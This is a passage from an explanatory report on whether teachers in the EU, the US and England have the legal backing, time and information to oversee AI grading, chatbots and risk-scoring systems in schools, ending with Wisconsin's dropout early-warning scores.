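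These requirements cover much of what Sterz and colleagues consider necessary for effective oversight, since they give the overseer information and the power to change an outcome. They do less to ensure good judgment, because a teacher may still miss a wrong mark after a vendor has warned her about automation bias.

The vendor has considerable freedom to decide what counts as enough oversight. Colonna (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Education (AIED)*, examines the Act's effect on universities and argues that the law in effect leaves this decision to software engineers and product teams, who turn broad principles into specific buttons and screens. Most vendors of high-risk education systems will assess their own compliance, since an outside body has to take part only when a system processes biometric data. Many will probably follow technical standards to show compliance, but general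 AI standards rarely address problems specific to education.

Colonna gives the example of a grading system whose human oversight consists of periodic checks for bias. These checks could be useful and might satisfy the regulator, but they would give no role to a teacher who knows that a particular student misunderstood the question in an interesting way and deserves some credit. A vendor could meet its legal duty while giving teachers little chance to use what they know about their students.

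### What the school must do

Article 26 sets out the deployer's duties (the full text is on the European Commission's *Article 26* page). For a school that wants to use AI to grade its end-of-year exams, these duties begin before the first exam. The school must assign people to oversee the system and tell students that AI will help decide their grades. If the school is a public authority, it must also check that the vendor has registered the system in the EU database, and it may not use an unregistered system. If the school will also use the system on teachers, for instance to compare their results, it must first inform them and their representatives.

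Article 27 also requires public bodies and private organisations providing public services to assess the system's effect on fundamental rights before they start using it. The school must describe how and for how long it will use the system, which students it will affect, how it could harm them, and what human oversight will be in place. Colonna worries that institutions without the expertise or money to do this properly will treat it as a formality. A primary school with few administrative staff is at least as likely to do so as a university.

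Once the system is running, the school must follow the vendor's instructions, monitor how the system performs and keep its logs for at least six months. The school must also ensure that any input data it controls is relevant and sufficiently representative. If the school has reason to think that the system presents a risk to students' rights even when staff use it as instructed, the school must stop using it and tell the vendor and the authorities without undue delay.

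The duty that matters most for teachers is in the article's second paragraph, which requires overseers to have "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". This goes well beyond American federal policy. Under the European rule, a school could not lawfully make a new teacher responsible for AI-generated exam grades if she had no training in the system, or if only the deputy head could change a grade.

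The paragraph doesn't mention time. A teacher could argue that "necessary support" includes enough hours to read the work, and she would have a strong case if the school gave her none. But the article's third paragraph leaves the school free to organise its own resources when it carries out the vendor's oversight measures. If a school assigns one well-trained teacher to oversee the grading of 900 exam scripts in a week, she can't read them all, and it is unclear how many she could leave unread before the school broke the law.

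### Why the work falls to teachers

Article 26 of the EU AI Act makes the deployer, usually the school, legally responsible for assigning human oversight. The overseers must be human but don't have to be teachers. A school could choose a deputy head, an exams officer or someone at the local authority.

Colonna argues that in universities the work will still fall to teaching staff and some academic administrators. Teachers use the systems, deal directly with the students and know the subject, so they become the institution's "de facto agents" in carrying out its legal duties. The university remains formally responsible, but its lecturers follow the instructions, watch for faults and question the results. She expects this to add to their workload and make them convenient to blame.

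Her argument is about higher education, but her reasons apply to schools too. Somebody has to compare the AI's grade with the student's work, and the student's teacher is the obvious person. Universities often have legal departments and learning technologists who can do part of the job, and many schools have neither. The main difference is that schools are more likely to belong to a larger public system. Where a ministry or municipality buys the software centrally, it could also do much of the testing and monitoring, and leave teachers to deal with individual grades.

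Colonna raises the subtler problem that when teachers oversee the same system for years, its output shapes how they assess students, structure lessons and decide what to emphasise. A teacher who has approved several thousand machine-written comments may come to regard their style, and the kind of work they praise, as normal. She would still have all the authority that Article 26 requires, but her judgment would be less independent of the system than when she started.

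National market surveillance authorities, which police product safety rules, will enforce these duties. Fines for most breaches can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, according to Eduverse, although each member state decides how far fines apply to its public bodies. People affected by a system can complain to the authority, and they can ask the school to explain the part that a high-risk system played in a decision that significantly harmed them. The authorities will be able to check whether a school named and trained an overseer, but they will find it much harder to tell whether the overseer caught any errors. Colonna finds little guidance in the Act on how to measure that.

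### What applies now, and what comes later

The EU delayed the high-risk rules because the technical standards that vendors need and the national supervisory bodies were both behind schedule. Some guidance is now out of date. The Commission's handbook for educators, published in March 2026, still gives 2 August 2026 as the start of the high-risk duties because its manuscript was finished in November 2025, so schools can disregard that date.

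Under the amended Act, a system already on the market before the December 2027 deadline is covered only if its design changes significantly afterwards. The European Union specified that this depends on when the vendor placed the first unit of that type and model on the market. A vendor could therefore sell an unchanged essay marker to a new school in 2028 without meeting the requirements of Articles 13 and 14. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if they haven't changed, which should bring in many of those used in state schools. A private school could in principle keep using an old system indefinitely. In practice, vendors update AI products so often that few will stay unchanged for long, but it isn't obvious which updates are significant enough to count.

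The Omnibus also weakened a duty that already applied to every school using AI, whether or not the system was high-risk. Since February 2025, Article 4 had required providers and deployers to ensure that their staff had a sufficient level of AI literacy, meaning the skills and knowledge to use AI in an informed way. Since 27 July 2026, they have only had to take measures to help staff develop it. The new text "does not require providers or deployers to guarantee any specific level". The European Union said that a strict duty didn't suit every organisation and burdened small ones in particular.

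A school whose teachers use AI to plan lessons might now comply by offering one optional webinar, even if half the staff miss it. But the Omnibus did not change Article 26, so from December 2027 anyone who oversees a high-risk system must still have the necessary competence and training.

A few rules already protect students. Since February 2025, schools may not use AI to infer students' emotions from their faces, voices or other biometric data, except for medical or safety reasons. A school therefore can't use webcam software to measure how interested a class is, so teachers don't have to catch that software's errors. EU data protection law also restricts significant decisions that software makes about a person without real human involvement. Neither rule provides teachers with training or support for checking AI output.

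### What the Commission asks teachers to check

The legal duties are a year away, and the European Commission's handbook is the most detailed guide European teachers have. It isn't binding, and the Commission doesn't intend it as guidance on enforcing the AI Act. It revises a 2022 edition that came out before the public rapidly adopted generative AI. In the foreword, Roxana Mînzatu, the commissioner responsible for skills, describes teachers as "uniquely placed to act as ethical guardians for their students".

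The handbook consists largely of questions for teachers and schools to put to themselves. There are twelve under the heading of human agency and oversight, and these bear most directly on checking:

| For the teacher | For the school |
|---|---|
| Do I know what to review in the AI's output, and how to check it? | Has the school given teachers professional development on AI tools? |
| Can I adjust what the tool proposes before a student uses it, and intervene during use? | Has anyone audited the tool for reliability in this setting? |
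| Can I detect a mistake or an inappropriate suggestion? | Who is responsible for reviewing and validating outputs? |
| Can I verify the tool's suggestions with my professional judgment? | Is there a policy on AI, and can educators override its decisions? |

The remaining questions are about what the tool is for, whether students think critically about AI and can discuss suggestions that make them uncomfortable, and whether families know about its role and can opt out where appropriate. Elsewhere, the Commission suggests that teachers ask themselves whether they understand why a tool makes a recommendation and know whom to contact when something goes wrong.

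Staff who worked through the twelve questions honestly would learn a lot about a product, and the school's column rightly makes several jobs the school's responsibility. But none of the questions covers whether the teacher has time to check anything. A teacher also can't reliably answer the question about detecting mistakes by herself. She remembers the errors she caught but has no record of those she missed, so she may sincerely answer yes while wrong marks go out every week. The school would have to test her, for example by comparing a sample of the marks she approved with marks given to the same work by a colleague who hadn't seen the AI's score.

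The European Commission treats a "no" as a sign that the school may need to do more, such as asking the vendor for clarification or adding safeguards, rather than as a reason to rule the tool out. That is reasonable for a voluntary handbook, but it also means that a school can keep using an AI system after discovering that its teachers cannot override it.

Some of the handbook's questions are difficult to satisfy, as its example scenarios show. In one, English teachers try out a generative AI model that gives students comments on the structure, argument and evidence of their essays within minutes. The first question the handbook suggests for this scenario is whether the teacher can review and adjust what the tool proposes before a student uses it. If thirty students submit essays during a lesson, she can't do this without delaying the comments, and their speed was what made the tool attractive.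 As with homework hints, reading a sample afterwards would be more practical.

In another scenario, a learning platform looks for early signs of learning difficulties, including some "that may not be immediately visible to teachers". Finding signs that teachers miss could make the platform very valuable. But if it flags a student whose teacher has noticed nothing unusual, her impression is poor evidence that the flag is wrong, and she would probably need a specialist's assessment to find out.

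The Commission recognises that responsibility for judging whether AI is appropriate is "shifting from developers to educational professionals and teachers". Developers of older educational software could make that judgement while building a product for a particular purpose, but teachers can put general-purpose AI to almost any use. The handbook suggests ways for schools to share the responsibility, such as trying a tool with one group of students first and agreeing in writing how the vendor will deal with problems. It also warns that a school may be unable to stop using a system once it is part of daily routines, which is a good reason to do most of the checking before buying.

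### Workload and autonomy

Education ministers from the member states addressed teachers' working conditions more directly in the Council of the European Union's *Conclusions du Conseil sur les enseignants à l'ère de l'intelligence artificielle (IA)* (2026), which they approved on 11 May 2026. The conclusions cover staff from pre-primary to upper secondary level. The English wording is in the Council's *Draft Council conclusions on teachers in the era of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2026), which all delegations had agreed in April.

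The ministers expect teachers to assess AI output critically, explain its limitations and possible biases to students, and help choose and evaluate tools where appropriate. They say teachers' needs include AI literacy, good professional development, help from educational technologists, and supportive working conditions in which teachers can exercise their judgment "responsibly and with confidence". The ministers want whole schools and education systems to share the work, "preventing undue burdens on individual teachers". They invite governments to take account of AI's effect on workload, assessment and administrative tasks.

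Member states don't have to accept the invitation, because Council conclusions are political commitments, not law. The EU leaves the organisation of schooling to its members, so it couldn't set a teacher's marking hours even if ministers wanted it to. The conclusions may still help a teachers' union that is negotiating over AI, because the union can point out that its own government approved them. But although the conclusions address workload, they don't oblige anyone to give teachers time, and the binding law on oversight doesn't cover it.

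The ministers also noted that AI could undermine teachers' autonomy, and they called professional judgment and pedagogical autonomy essential. This is in some tension with the AI Act, which requires schools to use high-risk systems according to the vendor's instructions. If the instructions for an exam marker tell teachers to review only the grades that the system marks as uncertain, a conscientious teacher may want to review the others too. The Act doesn't forbid this, but a school that has planned its timetable around the instructions may not give her the time. Colonna sees a wider conflict between EU education policy, which treats teachers as autonomous professionals, and the Act, which can leave them supervising a process that someone else designed.

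### England, and how the three approaches compare

The AI Act doesn't apply to schools in England, where the Department for Education relies on guidance. Under its policy on generative AI, staff who use AI to produce a document remain professionally responsible for its quality, as does their school. The Department's product safety standards, first issued as "expectations" in January 2025 and revised a year later, place more of the work on vendors. A product for schools should filter harmful content, record students' messages and the AI's answers, and alert staff when a student looks for something harmful. Its reports should be clear to non-experts and not too burdensome. That would help a teacher oversee a chatbot whose answers she can't read in advance, although the standards cover safety much more than marking errors. The strictest rule on marking comes from the Joint Council for Qualifications,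 which represents the exam boards. Under its 2025 guidance, a teacher who uses AI to mark coursework that counts towards a qualification must still read all of it and decide the mark herself. This protects students well but limits how much time AI can save her.

Of the three, only the EU has a general law that will require schools to appoint people to oversee particular uses of AI. None of the three guarantees teachers time for checking.

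| | United States | European Union | England |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must oversee | Nobody, under federal rules; the 2023 federal advice gives teachers a central role | From 2 December 2027, people whom the school assigns, in practice often teachers | Staff and schools are responsible for work they produce with AI; a teacher must decide coursework marks |
| Which systems are covered | No federal list; states and districts make their own choices | AI for admission, evaluation, level of education and exam monitoring, unless exempt | Generative AI products for schools; AI used to mark coursework |
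| What resources are guaranteed | None; schools may spend some federal grants on training | Competence, training, authority and "necessary support" for overseers of high-risk systems, with no set hours | None; vendors should supply alerts and readable reports |
| Who enforces | No federal body enforces oversight; districts apply their own policies | National market surveillance authorities | No regulator enforces the product standards as such; exam boards enforce the coursework rule |

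## Whether teachers have time to check AI

American, EU and English policies don't guarantee teachers any hours for checking AI, so teachers have to fit it into their existing working week. That is easy for some tasks. A teacher can read an AI-drafted lesson plan in ten minutes, and she would have had to think about the lesson anyway. But if AI marks essays for all her classes, or thirty students spend a lesson talking to a chatbot, reading everything takes hours that most teachers don't have.

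### The working week before any checking

American lower secondary teachers worked more than 45 hours a week on average in 2024, nearly five hours more than the average for the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries. *High satisfaction, high demands and changing demographics* (International Education News, 2025) quotes these figures from the OECD's Teaching and Learning International Survey (TALIS). American teachers also spend about six hours a week more than their OECD peers teaching, according to Education Week (2025). This suggests that they work longer weeks but have no more time than teachers elsewhere for work outside lessons, when most checking would have to happen. They also spent slightly less time working with colleagues in 2024 than in 2018, and they would need some of that time to get a second opinion on a doubtful AI mark.

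RAND's 2024 survey found longer hours than the OECD's. American public school teachers, from kindergarten through high school, reported working 53 hours a week, compared with 44 for similar working adults. The two surveys covered different groups of teachers, and neither figure is exact because both rely on teachers' own estimates.

Marking takes up a good part of a teacher's week, especially in England. School Vacancies' *Teachers in England younger and less experienced* reported that, in an earlier round of TALIS, full-time lower secondary teachers in England spent 6.3 hours a week on marking, compared with an OECD average of 4.3 hours. Teachers in England had only 1.1 hours a week for professional development, half an hour less than average, which is when they would learn to oversee an AI system. In a survey of British school staff by Tes, an education magazine, only 4% said they could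 do their work within their contracted hours. Lesson planning was cited as a reason for working longer by 73% of staff, marking by 60% and administration by 60%.

Nearly 30% of American teachers said in the OECD's TALIS survey that they were often stressed at work, compared with under 20% across the OECD. *TALIS 2024 Insights and Interpretations* (OECD, 2025) reports that 40% of teachers across the OECD found too much marking a source of stress. Yet the OECD also found that almost 90% of teachers were satisfied with their jobs. The case for worrying about checking time therefore depends on how many hours the checking would take, not on teachers being unhappy at work.

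### How long it takes to read everything

Suppose a secondary school teacher has 150 students in five classes, and each writes a 500-word essay. Reading them all at 250 words a minute, an ordinary speed for an adult, would take her five hours, which is more than the 4.3 hours a week that the average OECD teacher in the earlier survey spent on all marking. Comparing the AI's comments with the essays would take additional time.

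She would spend the five hours reading the essays even if she marked them by hand. AI can only save her time on the work that comes after reading, which is deciding on a mark and writing comments. The table uses assumed times of three minutes an essay for this work and one minute for checking the AI's mark and comment. When the AI gets an essay wrong, she spends the full three minutes doing this work herself.

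| What the teacher does | Time per essay | Time for 150 essays |
|---|---|---|
| Marks every essay by hand | 5 minutes | 12.5 hours |
| Reads every essay, checks the AI's work, and finds nothing to redo | 3 minutes | 7.5 hours |
| The same, but has to redo one essay in three | 4 minutes on average | 10 hours |
| The same, but has to redo two essays in three | 5 minutes on average | 12.5 hours |
| Approves the AI's marks without reading the essays | 5 seconds | 12.5 minutes |

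The minutes are illustrative, and a teacher who writes long comments would save more. But they help to test Colonna's argument that university lecturers who use automated grading may have to learn the software and then verify that its results are fair, which could take as long as grading by hand. In the example, the teacher saves no time if she has to redo two essays in three. With a better tool, she saves several hours even when she checks carefully, so Colonna's claim is too pessimistic except when the tool is poor.

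Colonna adds that lecturers who stop grading lose insight into how their students learn. A teacher who still reads every essay loses less of this insight, though she may think less hard about an essay that already has a mark.

The last row of the table is the most worrying, because approving everything unread saves the teacher more than twelve hours, while careful checking saves her at most five. If she has one free evening and three evenings' worth of essays, the AI system makes it very easy to finish on time by not checking at all.

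Chatbots produce even more to read. If 30 students each have a 20-message conversation, and the messages average 50 words, the class produces 30,000 words in one lesson, which take two hours to read. To keep up during a 50-minute lesson, the teacher would have to read 600 words a minute and do nothing else. If all five of her classes used the chatbot once a week, she would need ten hours a week to read the conversations, about a fifth of the working week that American teachers reported to RAND.

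These conversations add to teachers' reading, unlike the essays, because teachers never had to read transcripts of what students said to each other while doing a worksheet. A teacher doesn't need to read every word of a chat about fractions, but the 30,000 words may include a wrong explanation that a student believed, or a remark that should worry an adult.

### What a sample finds and what it misses

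The teacher could read a random sample of the output. Reading 15 of the 150 essays takes half an hour instead of five hours. How much she learns from the sample depends on how common the errors are.

If the AI has marked 30 of the 150 essays wrongly, a random sample of 15 has about a 97% chance of including at least one of them. So if she can recognise a wrong mark, she will almost certainly learn that the tool has a problem. But on average her sample will contain only three of the 30, and the other 27 students will keep their wrong marks unless she checks the rest of the pile, which would take up most of the time she saved. If the AI has marked only three essays wrongly, she has a 73% chance of seeing none of them and concluding that the tool has no problem.

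Reading three of the 30 chatbot conversations takes the teacher 12 minutes. If six students received the same wrong explanation, she has about an even chance of seeing it. If one student wrote something alarming, she has a 90% chance of missing it. Reading a sample is therefore a good way to test a tool, but it does little to protect a particular student.

A teacher is more likely to find problems if she chooses what to read, such as essays whose marks surprise her given what she knows of the students, or conversations by students who find the subject hard. This works for problems she expects, but does little for a quiet student with good grades whom nobody is worried about.

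Another shortcut is to have AI summarise the conversations. Thirty 50-word summaries take six minutes to read. In *AI as a Teaching Partner* (Liu, Esbenshade and colleagues, 2025), teachers rated more than 140 such summaries from the platform Colleague AI on five measures. They judged about two-thirds accurate without any changes and 90% easy to understand. Only four summaries had serious problems on more than one measure.

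These results are encouraging for a teacher who wants to know what confused her class, but less so for safety, because the summaries did not represent students who were frustrated with the AI well. The platform's reports on individual students similarly tended to describe curious students who were testing the AI's limits as less engaged and in need of extra support. A teacher who reads only the summaries is relying on one AI output to check another. She still has to read some of the full conversations to find out how far she can trust the summaries.

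### Whether AI saves enough time to pay for the checking

If AI saves teachers a lot of time elsewhere, they could spend some of it checking AI. In June 2026, the polling company YouGov surveyed 1,033 British teachers for Bett, an education technology exhibition. Among those who used AI, 51% said it had eased their workload, according to Government Technology's *Third of teachers say AI has not reduced their hours*. But only 35% said they worked fewer hours, while 55% worked the same hours and 4% worked more. *AI use 'cuts teacher workload but not hours worked'* (Kenney, 2026) reported that one in ten teachers said AI had increased their workload.

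A teacher can find her work easier and still have no spare time, because other tasks often fill the time saved. Some of that time may go to checking AI, but the published figures don't separate it out. Bett and the computer maker Lenovo, its partner in the survey, both have a commercial interest in the subject. However, Bett's *AI use reaches 80% among teachers in the United Kingdom* (2026) reports that YouGov weighted the sample to represent British teachers. The finding about hours is also unflattering to the industry.

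Teachers answering polls like this have to estimate how long they would have worked without AI. Trials avoid this problem by comparing similar groups. In autumn 2025, English researchers ran a randomised trial of Aila, an AI lesson-planning assistant from Oak National Academy, with 464 primary school teachers in 108 schools. The Education Endowment Foundation's *AI tool reduced primary teachers’ lesson planning time by a quarter* reports that teachers in the Aila group spent an average of two and a half hours a week on planning and preparing resources, 49 minutes less than the average of three hours and 19 minutes in the other group.

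An earlier trial had found a slightly larger effect. Teachers who used ChatGPT to prepare science lessons for students aged 11 to 13 spent 69% as long as teachers who used no AI, compared with 76% in the Aila trial. Some of the difference may be because teachers in the ChatGPT trial's comparison group were told not to use any generative AI, while those in the Aila trial's could use any AI tool except Aila.

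These trials are much better evidence than the polls, although they still relied partly on self-reports, because teachers recorded their use of Aila in weekly diaries. The times also reflect how teachers really use the tool. Aila suggests a plan and the teacher refines it, so the 49 minutes already accounts for the time she spent making changes she thought necessary. Neither trial found that AI harmed the quality of lessons.

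The results don't show how much of the two and a half hours teachers spent checking, or whether it was enough. New teachers and those less confident in their subject knowledge were the most likely to save time. They had the most to gain from a ready-made plan, but they may also be the most likely to miss a mistake in it.

The time saved is modest compared with the reading described above. In 49 minutes, a teacher can read 24 of her 150 essays, or about 12 of the 30 conversations from one chatbot lesson. The saving may also not last, as teachers' use of both tools declined over the ten weeks. AI planning tools can therefore save teachers enough time to check what the tools produce, and perhaps a sample of something else, but not enough for full oversight of marking and chatbots.

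### The work that AI adds

*Relief or displacement* (Dangol, Bowers and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 22 teachers in a large American school district that had encouraged them to use AI. Some described enormous relief. One high school teacher said AI had given her a work-life balance and cut her stress "like 80 fold", mainly by giving her something to think with when she was exhausted. A middle school teacher described teaching as an 80-hour-a-week job and valued AI's help with the bureaucratic parts.

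The same group described new tasks:

- One elementary teacher rewrote prompts "over and over and over again" until she gave up and moved on.
- A social studies teacher who wanted test questions about a graph had to describe the graph in words, because he or she found that the AI couldn't read images, and then edit the question heavily.
- Another teacher fact-checked nearly everything before posting it.
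- A middle school teacher who used AI for help with grading had to copy out only the content of each assignment, leaving out names and personal details. Sometimes he preferred to grade the work himself.

Some of this work is already out of date. Teachers interviewed in spring 2025 were using older AI systems, and current ones read graphs well. But even with better models, teachers will still have to remove names from student work to protect privacy, unless the school provides a system that it trusts with the data. They will also have to check facts for as long as they are responsible for what they hand out, although they may find fewer errors.

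Teachers in both the relieved and the sceptical groups mentioned the time it takes to learn a new tool. One said she got very little planning time and would have to learn on her own. Another became willing to try AI when the district offered a course that counted towards a pay rise, which is slight evidence that teachers will spend time learning if they are paid for it.

Correcting AI for students can take longer than correcting it in private. *When AI Breaks, Teachers Repair* (Yin, Karumbaiah and colleagues, 2026) reports on eight focus groups with 26 teachers in the American Midwest, held between July and November 2025. Several teachers had used automated feedback tools that contradicted what they had been telling their students, and the students then came to them confused about whom to believe. One teacher described having to go back and explain which comments mattered and which to ignore.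 Another said the tool "ends up being more work" because it meant correcting the AI's feedback as well as giving feedback.

The one minute per essay in the table above doesn't include these conversations. If ten students in a class each need three minutes to sort out a contradictory comment, that takes half an hour, probably mostly of lesson time. The teacher can avoid this by checking comments before students see them, which is a strong argument for tools that hold feedback until she releases it.

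The teachers also expected monitoring systems to create more work. One said she would have to double-check what had happened each time a dashboard sent an alert, and that this meant "more time on paperwork than time with my students". A special education teacher expected AI tracking of engagement to add to the documentation she already had to write. Others thought attendance and behaviour alerts would give them work that used to belong to counsellors and administrators.

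Yin and colleagues asked 26 teachers about problems they had experienced or anticipated, but didn't observe any classrooms. The accounts of feedback tools come largely from direct experience, so they deserve more weight than the predictions about dashboards. The sample is too small to show how common any of these problems are. But the teachers' accounts do show that a fair measure of AI's effect on workload has to include the time spent undoing what AI has told students.

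### Teachers who found supervising AI worthwhile

Some teachers have been glad to supervise AI marking. In spring 2025, 21 teachers from Washington State tried Colleague AI in their classrooms for seven weeks and helped the researchers improve it. Liu and colleagues describe the whole project, while *Implementation Considerations for Automated AI Grading of Student Work* (Tian, Liu and colleagues, 2025) focuses on the 19 teachers who used it for marking.

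The AI scored most of the 936 pieces of work students submitted. Teachers could see its feedback before returning their own feedback and grades. Students often asked whether a grade was right, especially when the comments were warm and the score was low. Tian and colleagues report that many teachers described the supervising role as "essential and empowering". It let them explain what they wanted and make grades fairer. An engineering teacher compared the AI to a new teaching assistant who gives a quick first reaction while the teacher makes the final decision.

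AI feedback was appealing partly because it was fast. One English teacher usually took two to three weeks to grade a set of essays, so even a flawed first draft of feedback was useful to her students if it arrived the same day. Checking that draft may be a better use of her time than writing perfect comments that arrive after the class has moved on.

The scores were less reliable. In one class, the AI marked some students out of 20 and others out of 10 on an assessment worth 10 points. Of the 13 teachers who returned a survey, 42% said the feedback wasn't useful, including 18% who called it incorrect or misleading. A maths teacher liked saving time, but only if the comments matched what they would have written: "Otherwise I have to re-do it anyway." When the researchers sorted teachers' remarks by topic, they counted 29 about problems setting up assessments and nine about saving time.

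Teachers in an ordinary school would face quite different conditions:

| | In the Washington project | In an ordinary school |
|---|---|---|
| Who takes part | Volunteers, who could skip any feature | Often everyone, if the district adopts a tool |
| Pay | The project compensated teachers for their time | Usually nothing extra |
| Time | About 5 to 10 hours a week for planning, lessons and meetings | Whatever is left of the week |
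| Help | Weekly meetings with the researchers, who also improved the tool | Depends on the school |
| Amount to check | About 49 pieces of work per teacher, in the part of the project devoted to marking | Up to 150 from a single assignment |

Even under these favourable conditions, four of the 25 recruited teachers withdrew at the start because they didn't have enough time. Several of those who stayed gave the same reason for not completing the survey on marking. Since the busiest teachers were the most likely to drop out or not respond, the results probably make supervision look easier than it is. Four of the nine people who wrote the full report also work for the company that makes the platform, though they reported many faults in it.

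The project still shows that teachers can find supervising AI rewarding when the amount is manageable and their corrections reach students. In Washington, a teacher who corrected a grade could see that it helped her student, whereas the university tutors whom Faas and colleagues studied couldn't tell whether their corrections mattered. But the project can't show how she would feel about supervising AI in the second year, with all five classes and no pay for the extra hours.

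### Attention during a lesson

To check AI, teachers need spare attention during lessons as well as time outside them. A teacher who gains two free hours on Friday can read Monday's chatbot conversations, but that is too late to notice a student being misled on Monday. Her attention during a lesson is limited, and the school can't increase it by lengthening her working week.

Liu and colleagues found that chatbot sessions went better when teachers walked around the room, showed students how to ask good questions and kept track of what they were doing. When teachers were less involved, students were more likely to treat the AI as entertainment or lose interest. The teachers valued a live view of the conversations, but reading it takes time away from walking around the room.

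In the focus groups, one teacher worried about forgetting to notice students' emotions "because you're just looking at this AI management tool". Another pointed out that a student can be very distressed and still look fine on the screen. A third feared that once a system flags students to worry about, teachers stop looking for themselves. These worries are not measurements, but a simple calculation supports them. If a dashboard raises four alerts in a 50-minute lesson and each takes two minutes to check, the teacher spends about a sixth of the lesson on alerts. If most of the alerts are false, she may reasonably start to ignore them.

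AI can also free up a teacher's attention. If a chatbot answers routine questions about the task, the teacher can sit down for five minutes with a student who is stuck. Whether she saves time overall depends on how often she has to attend to the tool, so a system that sends a few reliable alerts is much easier to oversee than one that reports everything.

Most teachers don't yet use AI in ways that put this kind of pressure on them. In the English survey that Wespieser describes, 54% of teachers used AI to plan lessons and 50% to make quizzes in autumn 2025, but only 11% used it in live lessons. Teachers can choose when to check a quiz they made with AI. Attention will become a bigger problem as schools give students more AI to use in class.

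### Whether anyone counts checking as workload

Governments have started to consider how AI affects teachers' workload. EU education ministers have said their governments should take this effect into account. England's Department for Education will judge its £23 million programme for testing AI in schools partly by the effect on workload, according to Government Technology. Workload is a better measure than the number of teachers who use a tool. But a programme that measures only total workload could appear successful because teachers had stopped checking the AI's marks, since approving them unread is the quickest way to get through them.

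To avoid this, researchers would have to record checking time separately and count the errors that the checks catch. The trials so far have measured planning time, and so will the next one, described in the Education Endowment Foundation's *Does guided use of Microsoft Copilot reduce the time teachers spend*. From February to May 2027, college teachers will keep a weekly diary of their AI use and planning time. Each entry should take less than five minutes, and a question about how long they spent checking and correcting the AI's output would add a few seconds.

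Governments could ask the same question in their own surveys. The Department for Education's *Working lives of teachers and leaders* included 100 long interviews about workload in autumn 2024, all with full-time staff who worked average or above-average hours. Standard categories such as marking and planning don't show how much time teachers spend checking AI, because a teacher who spends an hour correcting AI comments will naturally report it as marking.

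Colonna argues that the EU's AI Act overlooks how stretched university staff already are and how the added work could contribute to burnout. Schools can address this without waiting for the law to change. Before adopting an AI essay marker, a school could ask a few teachers to time themselves checking one full set of essays properly. If that takes eight hours, the school can remove eight hours of other work, use the tool for fewer assignments, or pay somebody else to do the checking. Otherwise, its teachers will probably approve many of the marks without reading the essays.

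## What teachers can see of the system and of students' use of it

Even a teacher who has time to check an AI system's output needs something to check it against. When AI marks an essay, she can read the essay herself. With a dropout risk score, she may see only a number and a colour, and she may not know when a student has used a chatbot at home.

She needs information about the system, about the particular output, and about how students use AI:

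| Information about | What the teacher needs to know | Example | Who usually has it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The system | What it is for, how often it is wrong, and for which students | The essay marker scores second-language writers too low | The vendor, if anyone |
| The output | What data went into this result, and why it came out this way | The marker overlooked a quotation in the second paragraph | The teacher, for essays; often nobody in the school, for risk scores |
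| Students' use | What they asked, how long they spent, and how much help they got | The student asked a chatbot to write his introduction | The teacher or an administrator, on school products; nobody at school, on private accounts |

Having one kind of information doesn't make up for lacking another. A teacher who can read every conversation with a chatbot still doesn't know how often it gets chemistry wrong in general. If she knows that an AI essay marker is wrong 5% of the time, she still can't tell whether the mark on her screen is wrong.

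### What vendors disclose about their systems

Teachers may not know which AI their students have. In August 2026, Google began adding its chatbot Gemini to students' accounts in Google Classroom, which schools use to set and collect work. Google's *Manage access to Gemini in Classroom* says the feature is on by default for users of all ages, unless a school had already turned it off for under-18s. Only an administrator can change the setting. Common Sense Media's *What to Know About Google Turning On Gemini for Schools* objected that Google was leaving it to IT administrators to notice such changes. Microsoft's chatbot Copilot, by contrast, stays off for school students until an administrator turns it on for those aged 13 or over, according to Education Week (2026).

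In announcing the change, Google (2026) told users to review everything Gemini produces because AI can make mistakes. That is true of every AI system, so it doesn't help a teacher decide which answers to check most carefully. She would learn much more from published error rates for Gemini's explanations by subject and age group. The EU AI Act will require vendors to describe the accuracy of high-risk systems, but a chatbot that only explains homework probably isn't one.

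Independent audits give teachers some of the information they lack. Common Sense Media, an American non-profit that reviews technology for families, rated the school version of Gemini "high risk" in its *AI Risk Assessment* (2026). It praised the privacy protections but found that Gemini treated a sixth grader the same as a high school senior, and that administrators couldn't turn off risky features such as mental health support. A teacher of 11-year-olds could learn from this to look for answers pitched at 17-year-olds. But Google has changed the product since the January 2026 audit.

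The vendor is in the best position to measure errors. A teacher who suspects that an AI essay marker is harsh on second-language writers may have only four of them in her class, which is too few to tell. The vendor may have essays from thousands of schools. The European Commission warns that data produced in schools can end up more accessible to commercial providers, and more under their control, than it is to the teachers and schools it came from. It adds that many AI tools may use students' data to refine their systems, sometimes without clear disclosure. A school can therefore supply the data needed to detect bias in a marker without ever learning whether the marker is biased.

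### What a teacher can see behind one output

In some products, a teacher has everything she needs to check a particular output. Google Classroom, for example, can now draft comments on students' work for her to review, and she can check each comment against the work. Windows Report's *Google Classroom Introduces Gemini-Powered AI Feedback for Teachers* notes that Google doesn't present the feature as an automatic grading system, and that it comes only with a paid edition or add-on.

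A dropout prediction, like the risk scores that Green examined, cannot be checked this way, so the person reading it has to rely on what the system's makers disclose. Wisconsin's dropout scores show how much can go wrong even when the makers disclose a fair amount.

### Wisconsin's dropout scores

From 2012 to 2023, Wisconsin's Department of Public Instruction ran the Dropout Early Warning System (DEWS). It used more than 40 pieces of information about students and their schools to estimate each student's chance of graduating from high school on time. Twice a year, schools received a list of students with each name marked green for low risk, yellow for moderate or red for high. High school counsellors, the main users, used the colours to decide which new ninth graders to look at first.

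Staff could see more than the colour, and more than many teachers get with an AI output today. The Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction's *WISEdash for Districts Dropout Early Warning System (DEWS) Dashboards* describes a score from 0 to 100, a margin of error, and separate ratings for attendance, discipline, changes of school and test results. A counsellor could learn, for example, that a student was rated high-risk for attendance because he had missed more than 20 days. The state told schools to treat the score as a starting point and combine it with their local knowledge.

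But the state's explanation of the score was misleading. It told schools that a student with a score of 60 was very similar to earlier students, 60% of whom had graduated on time. *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) compared the scores of about 215,000 eighth graders with whether they later graduated on time. The scores ranked students well but consistently understated their chances. White students with scores of around 35 graduated on time at a rate of 80%, as did non-White students with scores closer to 60. A counsellor who took the state's explanation literally would have expected most of these White students not to graduate on time.

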